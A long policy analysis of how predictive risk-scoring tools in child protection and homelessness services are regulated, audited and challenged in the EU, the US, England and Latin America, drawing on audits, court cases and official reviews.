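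No authority has to approve the model before the city starts using it. For almost all the listed uses outside biometrics (such as facial recognition), the provider checks its own compliance. According to the act's preamble, on EUR-Lex, this is because outside certifiers have experience with product safety, while these systems pose different risks. The preamble presents the limit on outside assessment as suitable for at least an initial phase, and lawmakers have kept the limit so far. In July 2026 they added a list of the types of system that outside assessors can seek approval to check. The list covers regulated products and biometrics but has no category for social services.

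A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must record its reasons and register the system, and a regulator can ask to see them. The Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of software that summarizes an interview when the caseworker was present and can check the result. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a model that predicts an individual's risk from personal records would usually remain high-risk if its use is on the list.

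Even when a provider assesses its own system, a supervisor can later demand the documents, order the provider to fix or withdraw the system, and impose fines. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a city may face a smaller penalty than its supplier.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the listed uses to December 2, 2027, mainly because standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use by then and intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. Without such a change, older systems intended only for private operators may never have to comply. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025.

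### Federal and state rules in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies how to handle "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, housing or access to important government services. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it and offer people a way to appeal. The agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The 2024 version of this guidance named child welfare and custody decisions.

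The guidance binds federal agencies in their own use of AI. It does not apply to Allegheny County, Los Angeles or a charity just because they receive federal grants. HUD would have to test a high-impact model before using it to decide who could enter a housing program, but the guidance does not require the same of a county that uses its own ranked list to allocate HUD money.

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but the law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. The governor signed a replacement on May 14. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

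Colorado's original AI law would have required users of high-risk systems to take steps against discrimination. Its replacement concentrates on notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) explains that the new law covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas including housing and essential government services. The new law also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

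That wording fits a housing list better than a hotline score, because the families whom Douglas and Larimer counties score have not asked for a government service. The 2024 law also applied only to people "doing business" in Colorado, so it was doubtful whether it covered counties. If the new law has the same limit, it could cover a private landlord's screening tool but not a county's child protection score.

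Laws written for government agencies avoid that problem. Connecticut passed one in 2023 that requires state agencies to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before using it. Child protection there is a state function, so the law applies to it directly. The agency does its own assessment, though, and needs no outside approval. In 2025 Texas passed a law that sets standards for state and local government systems that make, or are a controlling factor in, important decisions about access to government services. An agency could argue that a score is only advice and therefore not a controlling factor.

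Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked aides to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. Under the order, the draft should not override states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI. A state could therefore still require its child protection agency to test a risk model, even if the proposed law overrode a broader one like Colorado's.

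### Policy in England

English councils can adopt a predictive model for children's social care without asking the national government. Ministers support councils in using AI and other digital technology. The family law barrister Baljinder Bath, in *Predictive AI in children's social care*, argues for a pause. The disappointing results of tests by What Works for Children's Social Care in 2020 support her caution about prediction, but they did not lead to a ban or a required standard.

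General laws supply some of what a license would. Before a council uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess that risk. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection regulator before it starts. The regulator normally has eight weeks to reply, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. But the council itself decides whether a high risk remains, so it doesn't have to consult the regulator if it considers its own safeguards sufficient.

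Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the force was not excused by the manufacturer's refusal, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. A council that buys a family risk score relying only on the vendor's assurances could face the same argument.

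### Would a license help?

A license is attractive mainly because it would require someone to produce evidence before mistakes harm families. A test on past cases could have shown early how little the Illinois risk model and the Los Angeles housing questionnaire predicted. Japan's child welfare agency postponed its tool after such a test, but it ran the test voluntarily, and an agency under more pressure to show results might have gone ahead.

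Large vendors could spread the cost of a license over many customers, but a county that built a model for its own hotline would have to pay all of it. If the county bought a licensed product instead, it might end up with a less suitable model and know less about how it worked. Regulators could limit this problem by charging small developers less and supplying test data, but a careful evaluation would still cost money.

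Models also change after approval, as those in New York and Allegheny County have. Agencies might keep an outdated model to avoid the paperwork if every update needed a new license, but without any relicensing, the license would soon cover software that was no longer in use. US medical device regulators partly address this by approving a plan for certain future changes along with the device. The EU's act similarly lets a provider make changes without a new assessment if it planned and documented them in the first one.

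False assurance is harder to fix, because the accuracy of a tool's flags depends on where an agency uses it. Suppose a model detects 60 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 12.5 percent of other children. In a county where 158 of every 1,000 investigated children are confirmed victims, nearly half of its flags are correct. In a county where only 50 of every 1,000 are, it flags 30 victims and about 119 other children, so about one flag in five is correct. A regulator could accurately report the same two error rates for both counties, even though staff in the second have less reason to trust a flag.

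The rules around a score can matter as much as the model. A license for the software alone would not cover choices like Allegheny's household scoring or its default rule for high scores.

### Permission for one use, with an end date

A regulator could instead issue a permit for each specific use. The permit would name the agency, the decision, the people the tool can score, the threshold, any default rule, the data and the staff who see the result. It would expire after, say, two years unless the agency showed what had happened to the people it scored. Using a hotline score to choose foster homes would need a separate application, even with the same software.

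This would deal better with the differences between counties, and an end date would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Agencies can now keep a weak tool until someone else shows that it does harm. New York, for example, does not have to show that its housing voucher model still works as the training data age. If the permission expired, the city would have to check the model or stop using it.

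Local permissions would also create more work than a single license for each product. Fifty counties using the same model would need 50 permissions, and a regulator with too few statisticians might simply renew them all. A single license makes more sense for features that are the same everywhere, such as security or the accuracy of speech recognition. A regulator could check those once and use local permissions to cover thresholds, staff and results.

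The choice of regulator matters too. The federal Administration for Children and Families has a stake in spreading the technology. State licensing offices have experience with foster homes but seldom employ people who can test a model. A state auditor or civil rights agency would be more independent, though it would need new staff and access to confidential records.

Small agencies may see too few cases to tell a good model from a poor one in two years. A rural county with 300 reports a year, for example, might see only 15 removals. Several counties could pool their results and apply together, but each would still have to show that its staff used the score in the same way as the others. Otherwise, the combined figures could hide the fact that the score was doing harm in one county.

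## What can an audit show, and when does it lead to change?

Auditors can find serious faults in a tool that is already scoring families, but they can seldom force anyone to fix them. In one Latin American country, outside auditors examined a model that scores 3.9 million children and delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. New York City's child protection agency audited its own model, and the findings became public only because journalists requested them under a public records law.

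An audit is a structured examination of a particular tool's data, behavior or effects. In an internal audit, the operator uses its own staff. In a second-party audit, the operator or a funder brings in outsiders, and in a third-party audit the outsiders are independent of both. The type of audit affects how much the auditors can see and who decides whether anyone else can read the results.

### A national model in Latin America

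Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, examined the Latin American model in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry in charge of social and family policy. The international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) summarizes the findings. It does not name the country or the institution because confidentiality obligations still bind Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

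The model is supposed to find children who need support because their rights are at risk. It combines 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings, household and surroundings. The data come from seven government sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's own files. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with an alert for children in the top 5 percent of estimated risk.

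The model's proxy target is entry into a child protection program that separates a child from the family. The auditors looked at five candidate targets and found that the developers had picked this one because the model could predict it best, even though it wasn't the closest to a violation of a child's rights. Suppose two girls in different towns suffer the same beatings. A judge sends the first girl to a program, but the second stays at home because her town has no room in one. In the training records, only the first girl counts as a case. A model trained on many such records will favor children who resemble the agency's past caseload and tend to overlook children like the second girl.

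### What a score of 0.94 leaves out

The model's main measure of accuracy was an "area under the curve" of 0.94. The curve plots the detection rate against the share of other children the model would wrongly flag, at every possible threshold. An area of 0.94 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of children, one later separated and one not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94 percent of the time.

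That is a strong result. Allegheny County's Version 2 reached 76 percent on the same measure, but its task was harder because it had to distinguish among children who had already been reported.

But a caseworker doesn't choose between two children, one of whom is certain to be a case. The caseworker gets a list. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families, and at the threshold for alerts the model caught 73 percent of them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't give the model's precision, but it follows from their other figures. For every 100,000 children scored, the results would be:

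| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The precision is 219/5,000, or about 4.4 percent. The auditors did not report this figure. It is calculated from their rounded numbers and assumes that exactly 5 percent of all scored children get an alert.

A model with a precision of 4.4 percent can still be useful. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely to be separated as a child picked at random, and some of the 4,781 flagged children who were not separated may also need help, since the proxy target misses many children in trouble. One correct flag in 23 may be good enough if an alert leads a worker to offer the family a nursery place. But if it leads to an investigation, about 22 other families go through one for each child the model correctly identifies.

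The area of 0.94 does not account for how rare separation is, which the auditors describe as rarity inflating the figure. With the same error rates but 300 separations per 1,000 children, the area would still be 0.94, but about 87 percent of the flags would be correct.

The auditors recommended that the operator give caseworkers the detection rate instead of the accuracy, so that nobody would dismiss an unflagged child because the model is "94 percent accurate." That would alert staff to the 81 children the model misses, but not to the 4,781. Because an agency can reach a detection rate of 100 percent by flagging everybody, caseworkers also need to know the precision.

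### Whom the model flags

The auditors also compared how often the model predicted high risk for different groups. Their ratio was 0.77 for children up to age 3 and 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. Children who were citizens got high-risk predictions 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The ratio was 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for others, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model.

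These figures compare the model's predictions for each group, so they don't show whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than others. Teenagers may really enter separation programs more often than toddlers. The difference by citizenship is more worrying, because many migrant children have no national identification number. A migrant child who barely appears in the seven sources can't build up a record of warning signs in them, however bad things are at home. The auditors recommended checking how well the model works for each group. They also advised recording indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation, because leaving indigenous status out of the model had made the gap harder to monitor.

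The model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Children were about twice as likely to get a high-risk prediction if the records contained information about their mother, while information about a father was associated with a lower predicted risk. A child with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That may reflect real danger, but it may also mean that the agency remains suspicious of families it already knows.

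Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. Eticas had warned when the system was announced that it would end up detecting poverty, so the auditors had already taken a position. Their analysis may well be right, but nobody can check it against the full report.

Every month, the model scored children whom the developers had excluded from both training and testing, a fault that is hard to explain away. These were 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, and nobody knew how accurate their scores were. (The ratio for ages 14 to 17 is presumably based on 14- and 15-year-olds.) The model also gave heavy weight to some facts that were too rare for it to learn much from, such as substance abuse by the mother, which appeared in 0.3 percent of the training data. The auditors suggested handling such facts with explicit rules instead.

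The ministry could easily have made some repairs, such as adding a rule to stop the scores for 16-year-olds and telling every user what the model really predicts. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether it did either, but they assume the model is still running.

### Who gets access, and who can publish

The funder's backing gave Eticas broad access to data, but the commissioning institutions kept control of the report. The same auditors had a better experience with Robot Laura, software that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will get worse. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit, which was published in full in 2021. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors found that 67.9 percent of the flags for men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with only 39.3 percent for women of the same age. The software also tended to underestimate the danger to younger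 women, and hospitals that read the report can warn their staff about this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the report informed the software's deployer and a regional policy program, but they don't describe any change to the software.

Third-party auditors can publish freely, but they may have little information about the system they are auditing. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana. It could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires were able to use a published description to reconstruct a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and they found that its training data was contaminated. The ACLU's analysis of the Allegheny tool depended on the county records and model weights that the operator was willing to share.

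Courts can order officials to give auditors access to a system. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system that officials could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered experts found that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the case ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. Unlike the auditors of the child-welfare model, these experts reported to a court that could stop the system.

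Such cases are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have 234 known algorithms. They have a stake in the subject, since Eticas carries out audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of algorithmic auditors. Even if Galdon Clavell and Magaard missed several audits, most of these systems have never had a public one.

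### New York's audit of its own model

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) had all the access it needed to audit the model that picks investigations for extra review. In a fairly candid internal audit, which The Markup obtained, ACS analysts found that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases," because the agency investigates some families at disproportionate rates. They acknowledged that geography could partly stand in for race. They also wrote that the model's predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct," because severe harm to a child is rare.

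The analysts also found that the model was better at identifying past cases that ended in harm than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. If a unit can review only 3,000 of 50,000 cases, a model that is usually wrong may still be the best way to choose which ones. These findings may not hold for the current version, which ACS retrained in 2025.

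The agency hasn't studied how the extra review affects families, including whether it makes removal more likely. Marisa Kaufman, an ACS spokesperson, told The Markup that designing an experiment to test this wasn't feasible. But Larimer County, Colorado, ran a randomized trial of its hotline score, and New York might not need to randomize. ACS could compare families just above the review unit's cutoff with families just below it, whose cases are nearly identical except that they didn't get the extra review. If many more of the children above the cutoff entered foster care, or fewer of them were hurt, the review would be the likely cause.

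Kaufman also said that ACS uses audits to check whether the model performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups. That is an important test, but the agency's entry in the city's public list of tools doesn't include the results.

### A state watchdog that can only recommend

New York State's Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, can examine city agencies and publish his staff's findings. In 2023 his office reviewed how four agencies managed their algorithms, without testing any one tool in depth. It concluded that the city "does not have an effective AI governance framework," according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) did better than the other three agencies. It was the only one with detailed records of its AI tools, and it showed evidence of steps to address possible bias.

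The police department, by contrast, told the reviewers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, had evaluated its facial recognition tool. The reviewers found no evidence that the police had looked at the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. The department could truthfully say that the tool had been tested independently without knowing whether it had done well.

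When the Comptroller's office checked again in 2026, the city had "partially implemented" all three of the office's recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported in August. The city had not finished setting requirements for approving tools, procedures for data quality, or ways to monitor accuracy and bias. Some agency risk assessments were still voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office replied that it was reviewing the report and pointed to the record number of tools it had disclosed. The Comptroller can embarrass the city with reports like these, but the city decides how fast to act on them.

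### What the public registers leave out

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated tools that government bodies use. New York City's register for 2025 lists 86 tools from 19 agencies, up from 55 tools a year earlier, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation. Another 39 agencies reported none. A tool belongs on the list if it analyzes data with methods such as machine learning, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests.

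The register depends on agencies to report their own tools. The Comptroller's staff found that agencies told the city about 23 tools for 2020 and the city published 16. Pilot tools could go undisclosed, and the rules for contractors were unclear. The Department of Buildings let private inspectors use AI to check building facades but didn't think it was responsible for overseeing that use, so it kept no record of their tools. ACS relies on outside providers for prevention services, and a tool that one of them bought could go unrecorded too.

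The entries vary a lot in importance and detail. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* describes one about the environmental department using Google's Gemini to draw an icon for a noise app. It also describes an entry for a health department chatbot, which is vague about what staff ask the chatbot. The entry for the ACS risk model is much fuller, but it gives no detection rate or precision. Another ACS model, in use since February 2025, scores children about 100 days after their families start prevention services. Managers use the scores to decide which families' planning meetings should include an ACS specialist. According to its entry, ACS tested this model on 34,862 cases, but the entry doesn't include the results.

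City staff asked for public comments at four sessions in Queens libraries in the summer of 2025. Each session drew 10 to 30 people, so at most 120 took part in a city of more than eight million, though staff plan sessions in other boroughs. In response to the comments, agencies now have to describe their data in more detail and state how often they use each tool.

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 409 entries and finds many gaps. The register covers only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. About 86 percent of the systems are for internal use, and the entries emphasize benefits such as smaller backlogs. In 24.4 percent of entries, data practices aren't specified. Few entries explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or when they should use their own judgment. Some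 describe tasks that are bound to produce errors, such as classifying or summarizing documents, without mentioning errors.

The researchers call this "visibility without contestability." They studied the register's entries, not the systems themselves, so some agencies may train their staff well without mentioning it. Even a complete federal register would miss most family risk scores, because provinces and territories run most child protection in Canada.

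Even a register with little detail can help an auditor, who can't ask for records about a tool without knowing that it exists. ACS first disclosed its risk model publicly because the city had started to require these registers.

### The office New York has yet to announce

In November 2025 the New York City Council voted 48 to 0 to create an office of algorithmic accountability. The bill was part of at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The office is supposed to assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, take complaints from the public and carry out "corrective action," according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The summary doesn't specify whether that includes switching a tool off. Two companion bills call for citywide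 standards on fairness testing and independent evaluation, and for a public list of the AI systems the office has assessed, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives* (2025).

The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. As of early December, the city does not appear to have publicly announced that the office has opened. Six staff would each have about 14 existing tools to look after, plus any new ones.

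### A required audit that employers can pass on paper

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to help choose people for jobs and promotions to have an independent auditor test it every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. A state that wanted to require audits in child protection might copy this law.

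*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the required audit measures only one type of bias, disparate impact, and only by race and gender. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A tool that chose people by lottery would score close to 1 for every group, so an employer could pass this audit with a tool that did not assess whether applicants could do the job. A hotline score that flagged families at random would also look fair on this test.

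Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats a score as one of several equal factors doesn't need an audit. Many child protection agencies could use the same exemption under a similar law, because they usually call their scores advice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that fewer than 5 percent of covered employers published an audit. But if employers judge their own coverage, outsiders can't easily tell how many of the rest broke the law.

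New York City's consumer protection department is supposed to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The department did not use its workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology experts, though it could have done both.

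Complaints didn't make up for this. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 line, 75 percent never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't get through.

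A more detailed standard can have similar problems. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five audits of software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. All five could count as meeting the national standard. The standard's developers expected laboratories to limit the use of the software wherever tests revealed failures, but none of the five audits set such limits. The standard's wording allowed this because it required laboratories to "address" or "consider" an issue without setting a minimum amount of testing.

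When laboratories do set limits, judges can enforce them. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases in which judges excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside the laboratory's established range. A similar limit on the Latin American model would have ruled out scores for 16-year-olds.

### What a useful audit would require

To audit a county's hotline score, outside auditors need access to the model, the records of every family it scored and the decisions that workers made. The records have to include families whose cases staff screened out, because auditors can't estimate what the tool missed from investigated cases alone. The vendor's own account is a poor substitute, since vendors often leave out performance figures or give them without context.

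Auditors should test the version of the model that staff use now, on the county's recent cases and at the current threshold. They should report the number of flags, the detection rate and the precision, and name any group that the model scores but that is missing from its training data. They should also give these figures by race, disability and other characteristics that might matter, with the number of families in each group, because a precision of 20 percent means little if it comes from five flags.

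A model can predict well without helping anyone, so the auditors also have to look at its effects on people. They would track what happened to families after a flag, such as an investigation, an offer of help, a child's removal or a hospital visit, and compare the results with those of similar families who weren't flagged. In a small county this could take years. Until then, the auditors should describe the effects as unknown, because a lack of evidence doesn't show that the tool is harmless.

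The county should agree to a publication date before the audit starts, when nobody knows whether the results will be flattering. Evidence from medicine offers some support for this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research finding that 57 percent of large publicly funded heart trials reported positive results before researchers had to register their plans in advance, compared with 8 percent afterward. Other changes in research may have contributed to the drop, but it suggests how much a record can mislead when people can choose what to report.

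The county should also have to answer each recommendation in writing by a deadline and explain any refusal. It could still refuse, as New York's consumer protection department did in a written answer, so someone outside the agency needs the power to suspend a tool. Depending on the state, this could be a court, a state auditor with new powers or a funder that can withhold money.

Suspending a tool also has risks, because screeners without a score may miss children at risk or go back to less fair decisions. A suspension order could cover only the part that failed, such as scores for one age group or a default rule for the highest scores. The agency should decide in advance how staff will handle calls while the tool is off.

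### Privacy, cost and gaming

Privacy justifies restricting who sees the files, but it is a weak reason to withhold the results. Eticas worked with a database of 3.9 million children under a confidentiality agreement, and its published figures don't identify any of them. Small groups need more care, because if a rural county has scored only four indigenous families, a table of their outcomes could expose one of them. Auditors can merge or omit such groups, as they did with the few minors in the Brazilian hospital data, but they then learn little about those people.

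Testing for bias against migrants creates a harder problem, because someone has to record who is a migrant. A family may reasonably fear that immigration officers will get that record. The county could keep it in a separate file that only the auditors can open, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

Audits can also be expensive. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their own audits as small projects on modest budgets, but they give no prices. Allegheny County spent about $405,000 on two outside evaluations, which would be too much for many rural counties. A basic check costs far less, because an analyst can work out the detection rate and precision from past scores, the threshold and what happened to the children. A state could pay for a larger study of effects across several counties. Unhelpful flags also cost money in staff time. In the earlier example, 4,781 flagged children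 were not separated, and spending one hour on each would take a worker more than two years of full-time work.

Publishing details of a tool could help people game it. This is a concern for a housing questionnaire, because an applicant who knows that one answer is worth five points and another only one has a reason to distort their answers. It is less of a concern for a model that uses official records, because a father can't delete the record of an old jail stay. Auditors can also keep the weights confidential and still publish the error rates, since knowing that a model's precision is 4.4 percent doesn't help anyone hide a child's injury.

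An agency could game an audit by handing over its best year of data, or by raising the threshold just before the test to improve precision. Auditors can make this harder by choosing the period themselves, taking the records straight from the case system and checking when the threshold last changed.

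## Can people challenge a score or get redress?

No US court appears to have ordered a child protection agency to correct a family's risk score, or a homelessness agency to re-rank someone because their score was wrong. People have won cases over software, but mostly in benefit programs, where they had already lost money or care. To get a remedy such as a correction or compensation, a person has to learn that the agency used a tool, see the score and the data behind it, get an explanation, and reach someone who can reverse the decision.

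### How far a parent and a homeless man can get

Suppose the mother in the motel lives in Pittsburgh, and an ex-partner has twice reported her out of spite. His calls help push her family's score to 18, which triggers an investigation by default. Nobody tells her the score exists. If she hears about the tool on the news, the county still won't give her the number, and the investigator can't explain the score because the county's rules keep it from him. Federal law requires states to let parents appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, but opening an investigation isn't a finding. If the investigator clears her, she has nothing to appeal. She might still want the false reports erased before anyone calls the hotline again, but she has to wait for the state's deadline.

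Even people with lawyers might not find out that an agency used a tool on them. Defense lawyers in New York say their case files show no sign of the city's tool, and several lawyers and advocates first heard of it from reporters at The Markup. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to tell people when they had used an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision.

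Tom, the man with heart disease who sleeps in his car, can get a little further because he knows that someone interviewed him. Federal standards for homelessness databases generally entitle him to inspect his own information and ask for corrections, so he might discover that the interviewer recorded one emergency room visit instead of five. But he also needs to know his score and the threshold, and to find someone willing to rank him again. A federally funded housing program must give written notice and let someone other than the original decision-maker review the case before it cuts off a person it already helps, but someone still on the waiting list has no equivalent right. Even if Tom won, the apartment would probably have gone to someone else. And if his county scored him from records without an interview, he might not know there was anything to inspect.

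He would have stronger rights against a private landlord. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects him because of a screening company's report must tell him so and name the company. He can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the company generally has 30 days to investigate. A county that ranks him using its own records generally doesn't have to do any of this.

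### A baby taken into foster care

The best-known attempt to challenge the Allegheny tool arose from the case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney. In October 2021 their seven-month-old daughter wouldn't take her bottle, and they took her to a doctor, who sent them to a hospital. Staff there found her dehydrated and malnourished. A formula shortage had forced the couple to change brands, according to the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023). Both parents have disabilities that affect their memory or understanding.

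*Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes what happened next, according to the couple's lawsuit. Someone told the state hotline that the parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand that the baby needed more feeding. A caseworker asked Andrew how often he fed her, and he said twice a day, meaning only his own turns. His wife, mother and sister also fed the baby, who ate six to nine times a day, but the caseworker wrote down two to three feedings a day. Eight days after the hotline report, the county took the girl into foster care.

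*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (ABA Journal, 2023) reports that, according to the couple's lawyer, Robin Frank, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," when they asked how to get their daughter back. If the quotation is accurate, the caseworker knew something about a score that the county's rules were supposed to keep from investigators. The county declined to discuss the case with the AP and would not disclose any score.

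The Hackneys therefore can't show whether the tool made a difference. It could have, since the ACLU's analysis found that a family's use of county behavioral health services could add up to three points to a child's score. But a report about a malnourished baby might have led to an investigation at any score, and the decision to remove her came later. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal that the tool is "advisory only."

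Frank filed a civil rights complaint with the US Justice Department in October 2022. She also filed or helped with complaints for two other families, involving mental illness and addiction recovery. *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (Ho and Burke, 2023) reported that the department's civil rights lawyers had urged people to submit formal complaints about the tool. Frank says the department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. As of early December 2026, no finding, settlement or notice closing the case appears to be public. NCCPR (2026) doubts that the investigation is ongoing but says it doesn't know.

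The Justice Department has published findings about other agencies, including one that Arizona's child safety agency relied on stereotypes about disabled parents. In one case, the agency delayed returning a child because of generalized concerns about the mother's autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The Hackneys also sued in February 2024. According to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*, their suit names the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, but not the tool's developers. It accuses the county of discriminating against them, giving courts misleading evidence and providing no services for the first five months. WPXI reported that the foster parents had adopted the girl, but Ward wrote in March 2024 that a hearing on permanent custody was still two months away. The result of that hearing does not seem to be public.

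NCCPR reports that by April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. The lawyer for the couple, whose daughter is now five, argues that the county has a policy of ending the rights of intellectually disabled parents. This matters because a county is liable under federal civil rights law only for its own policies and customs, and caseworkers have absolute immunity for much of what they do in court. The ruling doesn't mean that the allegations are true, but it lets the family seek documents, which could include the score.

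### Why parents keep quiet

Some parents never complain because they don't know a tool exists, and others because they are afraid. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York, only two of whom had heard of the child protection agency's algorithms. The interviews weren't mainly about complaints, and the agency might dispute some of the parents' accounts. But the interviews show how risky it can feel to refuse a caseworker anything.

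One mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, went to the police with her baby to report that the child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child abuse hotline, and that night caseworkers came to her apartment and told her to undress the baby. She later signed a form releasing medical records without reading it closely because, she said, "I just wanted them out of my face." Another mother refused to sign such a form while her children were in foster care. She says caseworkers then lied to the judge and stopped her visits.

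The agency closed the first mother's case but still referred her to services. When she tried to leave them, she feared that doing so would bring new allegations. Her case closed soon after she threatened to get a lawyer. Someone in her position has little reason to ask about a risk score, since a complaint would prolong her contact with the agency and might make her look uncooperative.

Being flagged can also help a family. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) reports that several parents said it had raised their priority for public housing. A parent who thinks a high score might help them get an apartment has a reason not to dispute it, even if it also brings more scrutiny.

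### What due process protects

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to object. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), courts have treated public benefits that a person already receives as a form of property, which has helped people challenge software that cuts their benefits.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some of their budgets fell sharply. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, lawyers from the ACLU of Idaho got access to the formula and found serious problems with the data behind it. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. The state settled the following year and agreed to develop a replacement.

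In Arkansas, software replaced nurses' judgment about how many hours of home care disabled people should get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for several clients, and the lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A state judge threw the method out in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of it, rather than because of this error. An agency that loses a case like this can later adopt similar software by following the right procedure.

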